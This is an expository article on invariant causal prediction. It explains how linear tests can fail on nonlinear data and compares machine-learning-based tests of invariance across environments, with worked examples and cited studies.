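# Invariant causal prediction with nonlinear and machine-learning models

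## What is invariant causal prediction, and what goes wrong when a linear model is fitted to nonlinear data?

Invariant causal prediction is a statistical method for finding which of a set of measured variables are direct causes of an outcome. It needs data from more than one setting, such as several hospitals, several countries, or an experiment alongside ordinary observation. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, based it on the observation that the relation between an outcome and the full set of its direct causes stays the same when the setting changes, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome itself. A relation based on other variables may change.

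*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinical study at several hospitals. Hospitals differ in their patients and routines, so a variable can predict treatment outcomes well at the hospitals in the study because of local practice but fail elsewhere. A variable that is part of the biology of the disease should still predict outcomes at other hospitals. The original method uses linear regression to find such variables, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from nonlinear relations.

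### Causes, interventions and environments

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes and a random noise term. Take an invented drug study with three variables: the dose X₁, the patient's blood pressure a week later Y, and the number of follow-up visits X₂. If the dose affects blood pressure, and doctors look at both when they schedule visits, the equations are:

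- X₁ = ε₁
- Y = f(X₁) + ε_Y
- X₂ = g(X₁, Y) + ε₂

The noise terms ε are independent of one another and represent everything the study did not measure. Y is the target, the outcome whose direct causes the researcher wants to find. Its parents are its direct causes among the measured predictors, here only X₁. A descendant of Y is a variable that Y affects, directly or through other variables, such as the visits X₂. An ancestor of Y is a direct or indirect cause of it.

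An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. A trial that gives everyone 5 milligrams replaces the first equation with X₁ = 5. A hospital that prescribes higher doses intervenes more gently, by adding a constant to ε₁. Peters and colleagues allow both kinds of intervention. The researcher needs to know which data points were collected under the same conditions, but not which variables an intervention targeted.

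That grouping is the environment, E, which labels the setting each data point comes from. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, require that E be neither a parent nor a descendant of the target, Y. E may change the predictors, but it must not affect Y directly or be affected by it. In their main example, Y is a country's fertility rate, the predictors include child mortality and income per head, and E is the continent. A country's fertility rate does not affect which continent it is on, so E is not a descendant of Y. But they call it debatable whether the continent affects fertility only through the measured predictors, as it must if E is not a parent of Y.

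If the requirement holds and no unmeasured variable affects both Y and its parents, then

Y ⫫ E | X_PA,

where PA is the set of parents and the symbol ⫫ means "is independent of". Among patients on the same dose, blood pressure has the same distribution at every hospital. To see why, fix the parents at some value x. Then Y = f(x) + ε_Y, and only the noise is still random. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, spell out what this takes: the same function f in every environment, the same distribution of ε_Y, and noise that is independent of the parents. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, gives the name modularity to the assumption behind the first two, that no environment intervenes on Y's equation. Environments may still intervene on the parents. A generous hospital changes how many patients get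 a high dose and leaves the effect of a high dose as it was.

The same equation provides the link to causation. As Borriero and colleagues note, setting the parents to x by intervention gives Y the same distribution as observing them at x. The relation between Y and other predictors can change from one setting to another. Suppose one hospital books two extra visits for every patient. A patient with six visits there resembles a patient with four visits elsewhere, so the relation between visits and blood pressure changes, although the drug works as before.

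### Testing every set of predictors

Nobody knows the parents of Y in advance, so the method tries every subset of the predictors, including the empty set. Each subset is a candidate set S, and X_S are the variables in it. S is an invariant set if the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every environment.

A finite sample cannot show with certainty whether S is invariant, so the method uses a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that S is invariant. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a discrepancy between environments at least as large as the observed one. The test rejects S when the p-value falls below a chosen level α, often 0.05. Rejecting a truly invariant set is a type I error, and α is the maximum probability of this error. Power is the probability of rejecting a set that is not invariant. A set that the test does not reject is called accepted,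 but it may not be invariant, because tests on small samples often fail to reject false hypotheses.

The procedure of Peters and colleagues then runs as follows.

1. Test every candidate set S at level α.
2. Collect the accepted sets.
3. Report the variables that appear in all of them. If the test rejected every set, report nothing.

Write Ŝ for the reported set. Two lines give its guarantee:

- If the test accepts PA, then PA is one of the sets in the intersection, so Ŝ ⊆ PA.
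- PA is invariant, so a valid test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. Hence P(Ŝ ⊆ PA) ≥ 1 − α.

The coverage guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every reported variable is a parent. Twenty predictors give more than a million candidate sets, but the guarantee holds without a correction for the number of tests because it only requires the test of the true parent set, PA, to be correct. If PA is accepted, a wrong decision about any other set can change how many parents are reported but cannot add a false cause.

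However, Ŝ may leave out true parents, and often leaves out all of them. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the intersection is empty. Wu and colleagues say that the intersection is often empty with several environments too. Whether the guarantee holds does not determine which parents the accepted sets can identify.

Peters and colleagues applied the procedure to records of 4,739 American pupils to study what causes a pupil to finish a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments by whether they lived more or less than 10 miles from the nearest four-year college. Distance comes before the degree, so it cannot be an effect of it, and they assumed that distance has no direct influence on finishing the degree. The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 candidate sets of variables. It rejected the empty set because the share of graduates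 differed too much between the two groups. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had effects whose 90 percent confidence intervals, combined over all the accepted sets, excluded zero.

The two-line argument depends on PA being accepted. *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (2024) shows in a simulation what happens when that acceptance becomes less likely. Its test assumes normally distributed noise, and when the simulated noise had heavy tails instead, the rate of false causes sometimes exceeded the permitted 10 percent. Assuming the wrong shape for the relation itself can do more damage than assuming the wrong noise distribution, which is a fairly mild mistake.

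### What the linear version compares

Peters and colleagues mostly work with the linear model Y = μ + γ₁X₁ + … + γ_pX_p + ε, in which the parents are the variables with non-zero coefficients γ. A linear regression of Y on X_S finds the coefficients that minimize the mean squared residual, where a residual is the observed value minus the predicted one. If S = PA and the model is right, the regression has the same coefficients and residual variance in every environment. The linear test therefore checks whether one set of coefficients and one residual variance fit all environments.

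They give two ways of doing this. The first fits the regression to all environments except one, predicts Y in the environment left out, and checks whether the prediction errors are larger than noise and uncertainty in the coefficients would explain. It repeats this for each environment. The second, which is faster and cruder, fits one regression to the pooled data from all environments and tests whether the residuals in each environment have the same mean and variance as those in the rest.

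The test has to compare both regression slopes and residual variances across environments. In one constructed example, the parents of Y are X₂ and X₃, X₄ is a further predictor, and the second environment intervenes on X₃. Regressing Y on X₃ alone gives clearly different slopes in the two environments. Regressing Y on X₄ alone gives similar slopes, and only the unequal residual variances show that the relationship is not invariant. The test accepts {X₂, X₃} and {X₂, X₃, X₄}, whose intersection is the true parent set.

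Even for linear relations, the comparison is weaker than the full condition Y ⫫ E | X_S. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give the example Y = 2X + noise, where the noise has the same mean and variance in both environments but a different shape. The distribution of Y given X differs between the environments, but the linear test cannot detect the difference. This reduces power but not coverage, because a test that misses some differences still accepts the true parents as often as it should.

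The linear version has done rather well on real data. Peters and colleagues applied it to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 samples of normal yeast as one environment and strains with a single deleted gene as the other. They held back some of the deletions to check the method's predictions. Of the eight predicted gene pairs that could be checked this way, six were correct, compared with a success rate of 9.2 percent for random guessing. The other methods they tested got at most two of eight right. Because they doubted that the assumptions held exactly, they made a prediction only when at least one candidate set fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. When they relaxed that cut-off to 0.01, only 9 of 21 predictions were correct.

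Researchers still test invariance this way. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) compares regression slopes between patient populations with a standard chi-squared test.

### An effect reported as a cause

Now let the true relation be a curve. Heinze-Deml and colleagues constructed a case with the same arrows as the drug study, in which X₁ causes Y and both of them cause X₂:

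- X₁ = E + ε₁
- Y = X₁ + 0.5·X₁² + ε_Y
- X₂ = 0.5·X₁² − X₁ + Y + ε₂

The three noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 0.5. The environment shifts only X₁, so every causal assumption of the method holds. X₁ is the only parent of Y.

Consider the best prediction of Y from both variables. Putting the second equation into the third gives X₂ = X₁² + ε_Y + ε₂. Someone who knows X₁ and X₂ therefore knows the sum ε_Y + ε₂, which equals X₂ − X₁². The two noise terms have equal variance, so the best guess at ε_Y is half of that sum. The mean of Y given both variables is then

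X₁ + 0.5·X₁² + 0.5·(X₂ − X₁²) = X₁ + 0.5·X₂.

The squares cancel, so the target is exactly linear in X₁ and the target's own effect, X₂. The residual is (ε_Y − ε₂)/2, which has variance 0.25 and, for normal noise of equal variance, is independent of X₁, X₂ and E. A linear test therefore has no violation to detect in {X₁, X₂}.

With X₁ alone the curve stays. The curve X₁ + 0.5·X₁² has slope 1 + X₁, so it gets steeper as X₁ grows, and the best straight line depends on where an environment's data lie. Suppose E = 0 in one environment and E = 2 in the other. The best linear fits in very large samples are then these:

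| Candidate set | Best linear fit, E = 0 | Best linear fit, E = 2 | Residual variance, E = 0 and E = 2 | Linear test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | 0.25 | 4.25 | 1.13 and 5.13 | rejects |
| {X₁} | 0.25 + X₁ | −1.75 + 3·X₁ | 0.63 and 0.63 | rejects |
| {X₂} | 0.5·X₂ | 1.05 + 0.71·X₂ | 0.75 and 0.33 | rejects |
| {X₁, X₂} | X₁ + 0.5·X₂ | X₁ + 0.5·X₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | accepts |

The slope fitted with the true parent set triples from one environment to the other, even though the same mechanism produces Y in both. The procedure accepts only {X₁, X₂}, so it reports both variables as causes of Y, although X₂ is an effect of Y. With a large sample and a level of 5 percent, this error occurs in at least about 95 percent of repetitions, whereas the coverage guarantee allows at most 5 percent. The safeguard from the yeast study would seldom help, because {X₁, X₂} fits the data well.

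The mistake was rejecting {X₁}. The environment does not enter the equation for X₂, so {X₁, X₂} is invariant in the full sense, and accepting it was correct. A test that could fit the curve would accept both sets, and their intersection would be {X₁}, which is the right answer.

The example shows that nonlinearity can lead to false causes, although Peters and colleagues had argued that it would lead to the rejection of the whole model instead. But Heinze-Deml and colleagues say that the functions have to be "fine-tuned" for this to happen. If the variance of ε₂ is raised from 0.5 to 1, for instance, the best guess at ε_Y becomes a third of the sum. The squares no longer cancel, X₁²/6 is left over, and with enough data the linear test rejects all four sets and reports no causes. In a smaller sample, the leftover curve may be too slight to detect, and the test can still give the false answer.

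They also give a milder failure, in which the linear method reports a variable that is a cause of Y, but only an indirect one. Y depends on its parents X₂ and X₃ through X₂² − X₃², and each parent is a noisy square root of a multiple of X₁. Squaring undoes the roots, so Y is linear in X₁. The linear method accepts X₁ and rejects the true parents.

In their simulations on data from a range of nonlinear models, the linear method mostly returned the empty set and kept its rate of false selections below the 5 percent level. This is less reassuring than the coverage guarantee, because a method that wrongly rejects the true parents can still avoid selecting false causes if it also rejects every other set, or if the other sets it accepts have no variables in common. They recommend the linear version when there are strong reasons to believe the relationships are linear, since it should then have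 more power. Otherwise, one might run the linear version first and use a nonlinear version if it rejects every set, with a correction for testing twice.

Linear models can be compared across environments by their coefficients, but a random forest or a neural network has no short list of coefficients with a fixed meaning, and two such models fitted to different samples from the same source will differ slightly everywhere. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to fit one flexible model to the pooled data and test whether the distribution of its residuals depends on E. But the residuals contain the model's own error as well as the noise in Y. If the model fits worse where one environment has most of its data, the residuals will differ between environments even for the true parents, as they did with the linear model. A nonlinear method therefore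 needs a quantity that stays the same across environments when the set is invariant, and that a researcher can estimate well enough to test without knowing the shape of the regression function.

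## Which properties can be checked for stability when the regression function is unknown?

If the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every environment, then so are its mean, spread, quantiles and all other features. A researcher who does not know the regression function can therefore pick a feature that a machine-learning model can estimate, and test whether that feature is stable.

If a property can fail for an invariant set, a test of it may reject the parents of Y however much data there is, and the coverage guarantee is lost. It is less risky to test a property that holds for every invariant set but also for some others. The test then accepts too many sets, which reduces power but not coverage.

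### From the whole distribution to a single covariance

Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026), in *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, state that the full condition, independence of Y and E given X_S, holds exactly when, at almost every value of X_S, every bounded function of Y has zero covariance with every bounded function of E. There are two ways to weaken this condition. One is to check fewer functions, for example Y but not Y². The other is to average the covariances over the values of X_S, so that positive and negative ones can cancel.

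Stability of the mean uses only Y itself. Write m(x) for the mean of Y at X_S = x in the pooled data and m_e(x) for the mean in environment e. The property is that m_e(x) = m(x) for every e and x. It is also what a researcher tests by asking whether E helps to predict Y. Suppose one model predicts Y from X_S and another predicts it from X_S and E. If both are as good as possible, the second has the lower mean squared error by the average of

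(m_E(X_S) − m(X_S))²,

which is zero exactly when the mean is stable.

Predicting E instead of Y gives a much stronger check. The distribution of E given X_S consists of the probability of each environment, so if also knowing Y never changes these probabilities, Y and E are independent given X_S. Invariance is therefore equivalent to Y not helping to predict E once X_S is known, whereas E not helping to predict Y is equivalent only to a stable mean. The equivalence with invariance holds for any number of environments, as long as the model predicts a probability for each and the score rewards accurate probabilities. Counting correct guesses is a weaker check, because Y can change the probabilities without changing which environment is most likely.

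Quantiles lie in between. The 90 percent quantile of Y at X_S = x is the value that Y stays below in 90 percent of cases with X_S = x. Heinze-Deml and colleagues estimate such a quantile from the pooled data and check whether Y exceeds it equally often in every environment. If S is invariant and Y is continuous, the rate is 10 percent in every environment. Checking every quantile at every value of X_S would compare whole distributions, but their check uses only a few quantiles and one overall exceedance rate per environment for each.

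A fourth option is to compare the residuals of the pooled regression, Y − m(X_S), between environments, using either their entire distributions or only their means and variances.

The last property is the covariance of these residuals with the residualised environment, which is the environment label minus its prediction from X_S. Label two environments 0 and 1, and let p(x) be the share of the data at X_S = x that comes from environment 1. The residualised environment is then 1 − p(x) or −p(x), and a short calculation gives the covariance at x as

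p(x) · (1 − p(x)) · (m₁(x) − m₀(x)).

One property that can be checked is whether the conditional covariance between the response and the environment, given the predictors x, is zero on average over x. With two environments, this average is a weighted average of the differences in mean response between them, with the most weight where both environments are equally likely given x. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) points out that it is always zero under invariance but can also be zero without it.

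### Changes in variance, shape and slope

Small examples show what each check misses. In the next three, the set S contains only the variable X and is not invariant. Half of the data comes from each of two environments, X has the same distribution in both, and the noise is independent of X.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues use the model Y = X² + E·noise, in which the environment E changes the variance of Y. If the noise is standard normal and E is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, the mean of Y given X is X² in both. Adding E to X therefore does not improve the prediction of Y, and the residuals of Y have zero covariance with the residualised environment. But the variance of those residuals is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The pooled 90 percent quantile is about X² + 1.9, which Y exceeds in 3 percent of cases in the first environment and 17 percent in the second. Y also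 helps to predict E, because a large residual is more likely in the noisier environment. Guesses of the environment can be right 66 percent of the time with both X and Y, compared with 50 percent with X alone.

In the original example, E is a continuous variable, normally distributed around zero, rather than a label. In the last check, a large residual then suggests that E is far from zero but doesn't indicate its sign, so a model that predicts the mean of E gains nothing from Y either. A researcher would have to predict E² or the whole distribution of E.

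Suppose only the shape of the noise changes in the earlier example Y = 2X + noise, from standard normal in one environment to uniform between −√3 and √3 in the other. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so every check that uses only means and variances misses the change. Comparing the full residual distributions can detect it, but this needs a fairly large sample because the two cumulative distributions are never more than 6 percentage points apart. The shares of residuals above the pooled 90 percent quantile differ even less, at about 9 and 11 percent.

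This example also shows why counting correct guesses of E can fail. With equal amounts of data, knowing Y raises the success rate from 50 to 60 percent. But if nine tenths of the data come from the environment with normal noise, the success rate is 90 percent with or without Y. The uniform density is at most 3.2 times the normal one, which is too little to outweigh odds of nine to one, so the best guess is always the larger environment.

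The most surprising failure involves a change that anyone would notice in a scatter plot. Let Y = 2X + N in one environment and Y = −X + N in the other, where X is symmetric around zero and N has the same distribution in both. The pooled regression averages the two slopes and predicts 0.5·X. The residuals are

- 1.5·X + N in the first environment,
- −1.5·X + N in the second.

X and −X have the same distribution, so the residuals do too. Even a perfect comparison of the two residual distributions will accept {X}. The example comes from Heinze-Deml and colleagues, but their printed version multiplies one of the noise terms by 0.3, which would make the residual variances differ and reveal the change.

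Two other checks also miss the change because of the same symmetry. The pooled quantile at x lies as far above 0.5·x as the one at −x lies above −0.5·x, so the exceedance rates are equal in the two environments. The difference in means is 3x and p(x) is one half, so the covariance of E and Y at x is 0.75·x, which averages to zero. Adding E as a predictor of Y reveals the change because it reduces the mean squared error by 2.25 times the variance of X.

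Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest remedying the residual comparison by testing in each environment whether the residuals are uncorrelated with X. In this example, the correlation is positive in one environment and negative in the other. For the covariance check, Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann (2021), in *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure*, multiply the product of the two residuals by a weight that depends on X_S before averaging. With weight 1 for positive X and −1 for negative X, the average becomes 0.75 times the mean of |X|, which is not zero. They show that some bounded weight detects the change whenever the covariance is nonzero over a range of X_S with positive probability. No weight can detect the changes in variance and shape above, because the covariance is zero at every x.

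### Additive and non-additive noise

All the properties so far hold for an invariant set, except that comparing residual distributions also requires additive noise, meaning that Y = f(X_PA) + ε with ε independent of the parents. The parents then shift the distribution of Y but do not change its width or shape. A perfect regression on the parents leaves ε as the residual, and ε has the same distribution in every environment.

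A set of predictors can be invariant even if the residuals are distributed differently across environments. Let Y = X·N, where N is standard normal and independent of X, and let X have mean zero, with variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Given X = x, Y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation |x| in both environments, so {X} is invariant. But the best prediction of Y is zero for every x, so the residual is Y itself. Its variance is the average of X², which is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The residual test therefore tends to reject the true parent, and does so more reliably as the sample grows, although the environments differ only in the distribution of X.

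The other checks do not have this problem. The mean of Y is zero in both environments. Given X = x, the 90 percent quantile of Y is 1.28·|x|, and Y exceeds it 10 percent of the time in each environment. Once X is known, Y provides no information about the environment.

The table shows the result each check would give in very large samples with perfectly fitted models. A test should reject the first three examples, which are violations, and accept the set in the last column, which is invariant.

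| Property | Does invariance imply it? | Variance changes | Shape changes | Slopes 2 and −1 | Y = X·N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution of Y given X_S | yes, equivalent | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Mean of Y given X_S | yes | misses | misses | rejects | accepts |
| E does not help to predict Y (squared error) | yes, same as stable mean | misses | misses | rejects | accepts |
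| Y does not help to predict E (probabilities) | yes, equivalent | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Exceedance rates of pooled quantiles | yes, if Y is continuous | rejects | rejects | misses | accepts |
| Full distribution of pooled residuals | only with additive noise | rejects | rejects | misses | wrongly rejects |
| Mean and variance of pooled residuals | only with additive noise | rejects | misses | misses | wrongly rejects |
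| Average covariance with residualised environment | yes | misses | misses | misses | accepts |

The covariance misses every violation in these examples because in each one the difference in means is either zero or cancels exactly. If the second environment had a higher mean at every x, the covariance would not be zero. The covariance also has an advantage over stronger comparisons of the same residuals, as an example by Shah and Peters shows. In the notation used here, let the environment be continuous, with E = X·M and Y = X·N, where X, M and N are independent standard normal variables. Y and E are independent given X, so {X} is invariant. Both have conditional mean zero, so the residuals are Y and E themselves. Their covariance is zero, as it should be for an invariant set, but they are not independent, because both tend to be large in magnitude when X is far from zero. A test for independence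 of the residuals would therefore wrongly reject {X}.

How much this matters depends on the type of outcome. Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, note that the usual models for categories, counts and survival times do not in general have additive noise. For example, if a yes-or-no outcome is coded 1 and 0 and the probability of "yes" at x is q, the residual is 1 − q or −q, with variance q(1 − q). That variance is 0.25 for q = 0.5 but 0.09 for q = 0.9. An environment with more patients at high risk will therefore have a different residual variance, even if risk depends on the parents in the same way.

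Quantiles are no better for a yes-or-no outcome. If the probability of "yes" is 0.1 at one value of X_S and 0.4 at another, the median is 0 at both, but Y exceeds it in 10 percent of cases at the first value and 40 percent at the second. Environments that mix the two values in different proportions will therefore have different exceedance rates. The mean becomes more informative, because the probability of "yes" determines the whole distribution. A stable mean is then equivalent to invariance. Scheidegger and colleagues show that, with two environments, zero covariance at almost every value of X_S is also equivalent to invariance, although zero average covariance is not.

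### Comparing whole distributions with kernels

Kernel methods compare whole distributions without a model of their shape. A kernel k(y, y′) measures how similar two values are. Each kernel corresponds to a list of transformations, called features, and k(y, y′) is the inner product of the features of y and the features of y′. The linear kernel k(y, y′) = y·y′ has one feature, y itself. The kernel (1 + y·y′)² has the features 1, √2·y and y². The Gaussian kernel, which decreases with the squared distance between y and y′, has infinitely many features.

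The mean embedding of a distribution is the average of the kernel's features over that distribution. With the features 1, y and y², the embedding contains the mean and the average square, so two distributions with the same mean and variance have the same embedding. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic.

A conditional mean embedding does the same for the distribution of Y at each value of X_S. Patel writes it as an operator C_e, a linear map that takes the features of x to the average features of Y at X_S = x in environment e. A set is invariant, in this definition, if the operators of all environments are equal. Its distance from invariance is

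D(S) = Σ_e ‖C_e − C̄‖²,

where C̄ is the average operator and the norm generalises the square root of the sum of squared entries of a matrix. D(S) is zero exactly when the operators agree.

In the example with slopes 2 and −1, if the kernels on X and Y are both linear, each operator is a single number, the slope. The slopes average 0.5, so D(S) = 1.5² + (−1.5)² = 4.5. Comparing the operators directly therefore reveals the difference that pooling the residuals hid.

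Patel proves that operator equality is equivalent to Y ⫫ E | X_S if the operators exist, the kernel on Y is characteristic and the environments cover the same values of X_S. If the operators are equal, applying them to the features of any x gives equal embeddings, and a characteristic kernel then guarantees equal distributions. Conversely, equal distributions at every x give equal embeddings, so the operators agree on the features of every x and therefore on everything built from them. The definition needs no parametric model of Y and measures the violation with a single number, but it does not identify more causes than the original condition.

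The kernel on Y determines what the test compares. With a linear kernel, the embedding is the mean, and Patel notes that the definition then reduces to stability of the mean of Y given X_S. D(S) would therefore be zero in the example where only the variance changes. Adding the feature y² would detect that change, since the average of Y² at x is x⁴ + 1 in one environment and x⁴ + 4 in the other. The change from normal to uniform noise would still go undetected, because the two distributions have the same first three moments. Their fourth moments differ, at 3 for the normal and 1.8 for the uniform. A Gaussian kernel can detect all of these changes, so the researcher does not have to guess which moment will change.

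Even with a rich kernel on Y, a test that averages over X_S can miss a difference between environments. The test by Bergen and colleagues uses kernels on Y and E but averages the resulting covariances over X_S. It can detect a difference between slopes 2 and −1, because Y² is larger on average where the slope is 2. With slopes 1 and −1, Y has the same overall distribution in both environments, and all the averaged covariances are zero. Miyazaki and Uematsu (2025), in *Testing Conditional Independence via the Spectral Generalized Covariance Measure*, avoid this by multiplying the residual features of the two variables by features of X_S before averaging. They prove that, with suitable kernels, the result is zero only under conditional independence. Bergen and colleagues considered a similar step, combining one of the two tested variables with X_S in a joint kernel, but decided against it because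 it can raise the type I error rate in finite samples.

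## How are the tests carried out with a machine-learning model, and how did they compare?

A test of one candidate set takes the target Y, the environment E and the predictors X_S, and returns a p-value. Heinze-Deml and colleagues describe six tests that use a fitted model to account for X_S and then check whether Y still depends on E. *Nonlinear Conditional Independence Tests* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Munk, 2019) provides code for all six in the R package CondIndTests.

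### Comparing residuals between environments

The invariant residual distribution test is the simplest of the six. It has four steps:

1. Fit one model of Y given X_S to the data of all environments together.
2. Calculate the residual of every data point.
3. For each environment, test whether its residuals have the same distribution as the residuals of all the other environments combined.
4. Multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests.

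The last step is a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, and the correction keeps the total probability of one from exceeding the chosen level. With two environments, a single test is enough because comparing A with B is the same as comparing B with A.

The model in step 1 is either a random forest or a generalised additive model. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. A generalised additive model sums one smooth curve per predictor, so it can fit any smooth effect of a single predictor but not interactions between predictors.

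Step 3 also has two options. The first is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and can in principle detect any difference between them. The other option combines two more specialised tests. The Wilcoxon test ranks all residuals and checks whether one environment has unusually high or low ranks. Levene's test compares the spread of the residuals, measured by their average distance from the centre of their own environment. The combined p-value is twice the smaller of the two tests' p-values, after the correction for several environments.

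Here is an invented data set for the drug study, with eight patients at each of two hospitals. Each number is the drop in one patient's blood pressure, in points.

| | 5 mg | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.8, 2.3, 3.6, 4.6, 6.9 | 10.6, 13.5 | 14.5 |
| Hospital B | 5.8 | 9.6, 14.3 | 13.8, 15.0, 16.2, 17.2, 19.3 |
| Mean of both hospitals | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The dose is the only predictor, so there are two candidate sets, the empty set and the dose alone. For the empty set, the pooled model predicts the overall mean of 10.5 for everyone. The residuals average −3.4 at hospital A and +3.4 at hospital B. When all 16 residuals are ranked from lowest to highest, the ranks add up to 45 at A and 91 at B. If the residuals had the same distribution at both hospitals, each sum would be about 68. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.015 and Levene's test gives 0.41. Twice the smaller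 p-value is 0.03, so the combined test rejects the empty set at the 5 percent level.

For the set {dose}, a model that is flexible enough predicts the mean at each dose, which is 4, 12 or 16. The residuals are then:

- hospital A: −3.2, −1.7, −0.4, 0.6, 2.9, −1.4, 1.5, −1.5
- hospital B: 1.8, −2.4, 2.3, −2.2, −1.0, 0.2, 1.2, 3.3

The rank sums are now 61 and 75, which gives a Wilcoxon p-value of about 0.5. Levene's test gives a p-value of 0.73. Twice the smaller p-value is about 1, so the test accepts {dose}. Because {dose} is the only accepted set, the procedure reports the dose as a cause.

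The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would have given a different result. At hospital A, seven of eight patients had a fall of 13.5 points or less, compared with two of eight at hospital B. This gap of 5/8 has a p-value of 0.087, so the test accepts the empty set. It also accepts {dose}, with a p-value of 0.98. The two accepted sets have no variable in common, so the procedure reports no variables. A test for every kind of difference needs more data to detect a shift than a test designed for shifts.

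More environments also make rejection harder. With three hospitals, the smallest Wilcoxon p-value is multiplied by three and then by two, so the test rejects at the 5 percent level only if that p-value is below 0.0083.

The residual test uses all the data for both fitting and testing. It compares groups of residuals, so E has to be a category, such as a hospital. The noise also has to be additive, as the example Y = X·N showed.

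### Counting how often Y exceeds a quantile

Invariant conditional quantile prediction does not need additive noise. It replaces the ordinary random forest with a quantile regression forest. An ordinary forest predicts Y at a point x by averaging the Y values of training points that its trees group with x. A quantile regression forest keeps all of these values and estimates a quantile from their distribution.

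Heinze-Deml and colleagues fit such a forest to the pooled data and predict the 10, 50 and 90 percent quantiles for every data point. For each quantile and environment, they count the points above and below their predicted quantile, separately for points inside and outside the environment. They then use Fisher's exact test to calculate the probability of counts at least this uneven if exceeding the quantile had nothing to do with the environment.

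Suppose two hospitals have 200 patients each, and the outcome exceeds its predicted 90 percent quantile for 12 patients at one and 28 at the other. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.012. Checking three quantiles takes three tests, so the corrected p-value is just under 0.04. With six environments there would be 18 tests, and the same counts would no longer be enough for a rejection. This test, too, requires E to be categorical.

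### Checking whether a prediction improves

Invariant target prediction tests whether E helps to predict Y. In the simulations, Heinze-Deml and colleagues fit two models to two thirds of the data, one predicting Y from X_S and E and the other from X_S alone. They compare the prediction errors on the remaining third. The split is necessary because an extra predictor nearly always improves the fit to the training data, even if it is pure noise. The p-value comes from an F-test, which compares the squared errors, or from a Wilcoxon test on the differences between the absolute errors. Both tests are one-sided, since only better prediction with E counts as evidence against invariance. E may be continuous and consist of several variables.

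At each split, a tree in a random forest considers a random selection of the predictors, and the size of this selection depends on how many predictors there are. Adding E would therefore change how the forest grows, even if E were useless. To avoid this, the model without E receives a randomly shuffled copy of E, which carries no information.

Invariant environment prediction swaps the roles of Y and E. One forest predicts the environment from X_S and Y, and the other from X_S and a shuffled copy of Y. A chi-squared test then compares the two forests' proportions of correct predictions on the held-out data. If E is continuous, a Wilcoxon test compares their prediction errors instead.

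Counting correct guesses can miss a violation that probabilities would reveal, as the example with the larger environment showed. The chi-squared test loses more power because it treats the two proportions as if they came from different data points. Suppose the forest with Y classifies 200 of 333 held-out points correctly and the forest without it classifies 180 correctly. The one-sided p-value is about 0.07, which is not low enough to reject. But both forests may be right on the same 170 points. Then only the forest with Y is right on 30 points, and only the forest without it is right on 10. If Y were useless, the probability that the forest with Y would be right on at least 30 of those 40 points would be about 0.001.

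A more recent version of the test corrects both weaknesses. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* compares the cross-entropy of the two models, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the true environment. A paired t-test compares the two models' losses point by point.

### Predicting the residuals

The residual prediction test first regresses Y on a long list of nonlinear functions of X_S by ordinary least squares, then checks whether anything predictable is left in the residuals. A researcher who knows the form of the relation, for instance a cubic polynomial, can supply the functions. The test's p-value comes from simulated data.

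Otherwise the test uses random features, which approximate the features of a kernel. Fourier features are sine and cosine waves with random frequencies. Nyström features measure how similar a data point is to other, randomly chosen data points. By default, the package chooses a quarter of the data points for this, according to Heinze-Deml and colleagues.

To see why simulation works, let P be the matrix that turns the observed values of Y into the fitted ones, and let I be the identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. Suppose that Y = f(X_S) + σε, where σ is the unknown size of the noise, and that f is a combination of the chosen functions. The regression then fits f exactly, so the residuals are (I − P)σε. Dividing them by their length gives

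(I − P)ε / ‖(I − P)ε‖.

These residuals no longer depend on f or σ, so if ε is normally distributed, we can simulate as many sets of them as needed without knowing the true relation.

The test then uses a random forest to predict the scaled residuals from E and X_S, and measures its accuracy. In the simulation study, Heinze-Deml and colleagues repeated this with 250 sets of artificial noise. The p-value is the share of these sets that the forest predicted at least as well as the real residuals. They also used the forest to predict the absolute values of the residuals, because a change in variance leaves the mean residual at zero. E may be continuous or consist of several variables.

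The simulated p-value is reliable only if the listed functions can represent f. Otherwise, some of the relation between Y and X_S remains in the residuals. The forest can detect this relation using X_S alone, and the test then rejects the set even though the relation does not involve E. The test also requires additive noise with the assumed distribution.

### Comparing similarities with kernels

The kernel conditional independence test measures the similarity of every pair of data points, once for Y and once for E. If E is categorical, the similarity is 1 for two points from the same environment and 0 otherwise. If E is continuous, the test measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel.

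Collect the similarities in matrices K_Y and K_E, and let K_X be the corresponding matrix for X_S. The test has to remove what X_S predicts. It does so with kernel ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises complicated functions, by multiplying each matrix from both sides by

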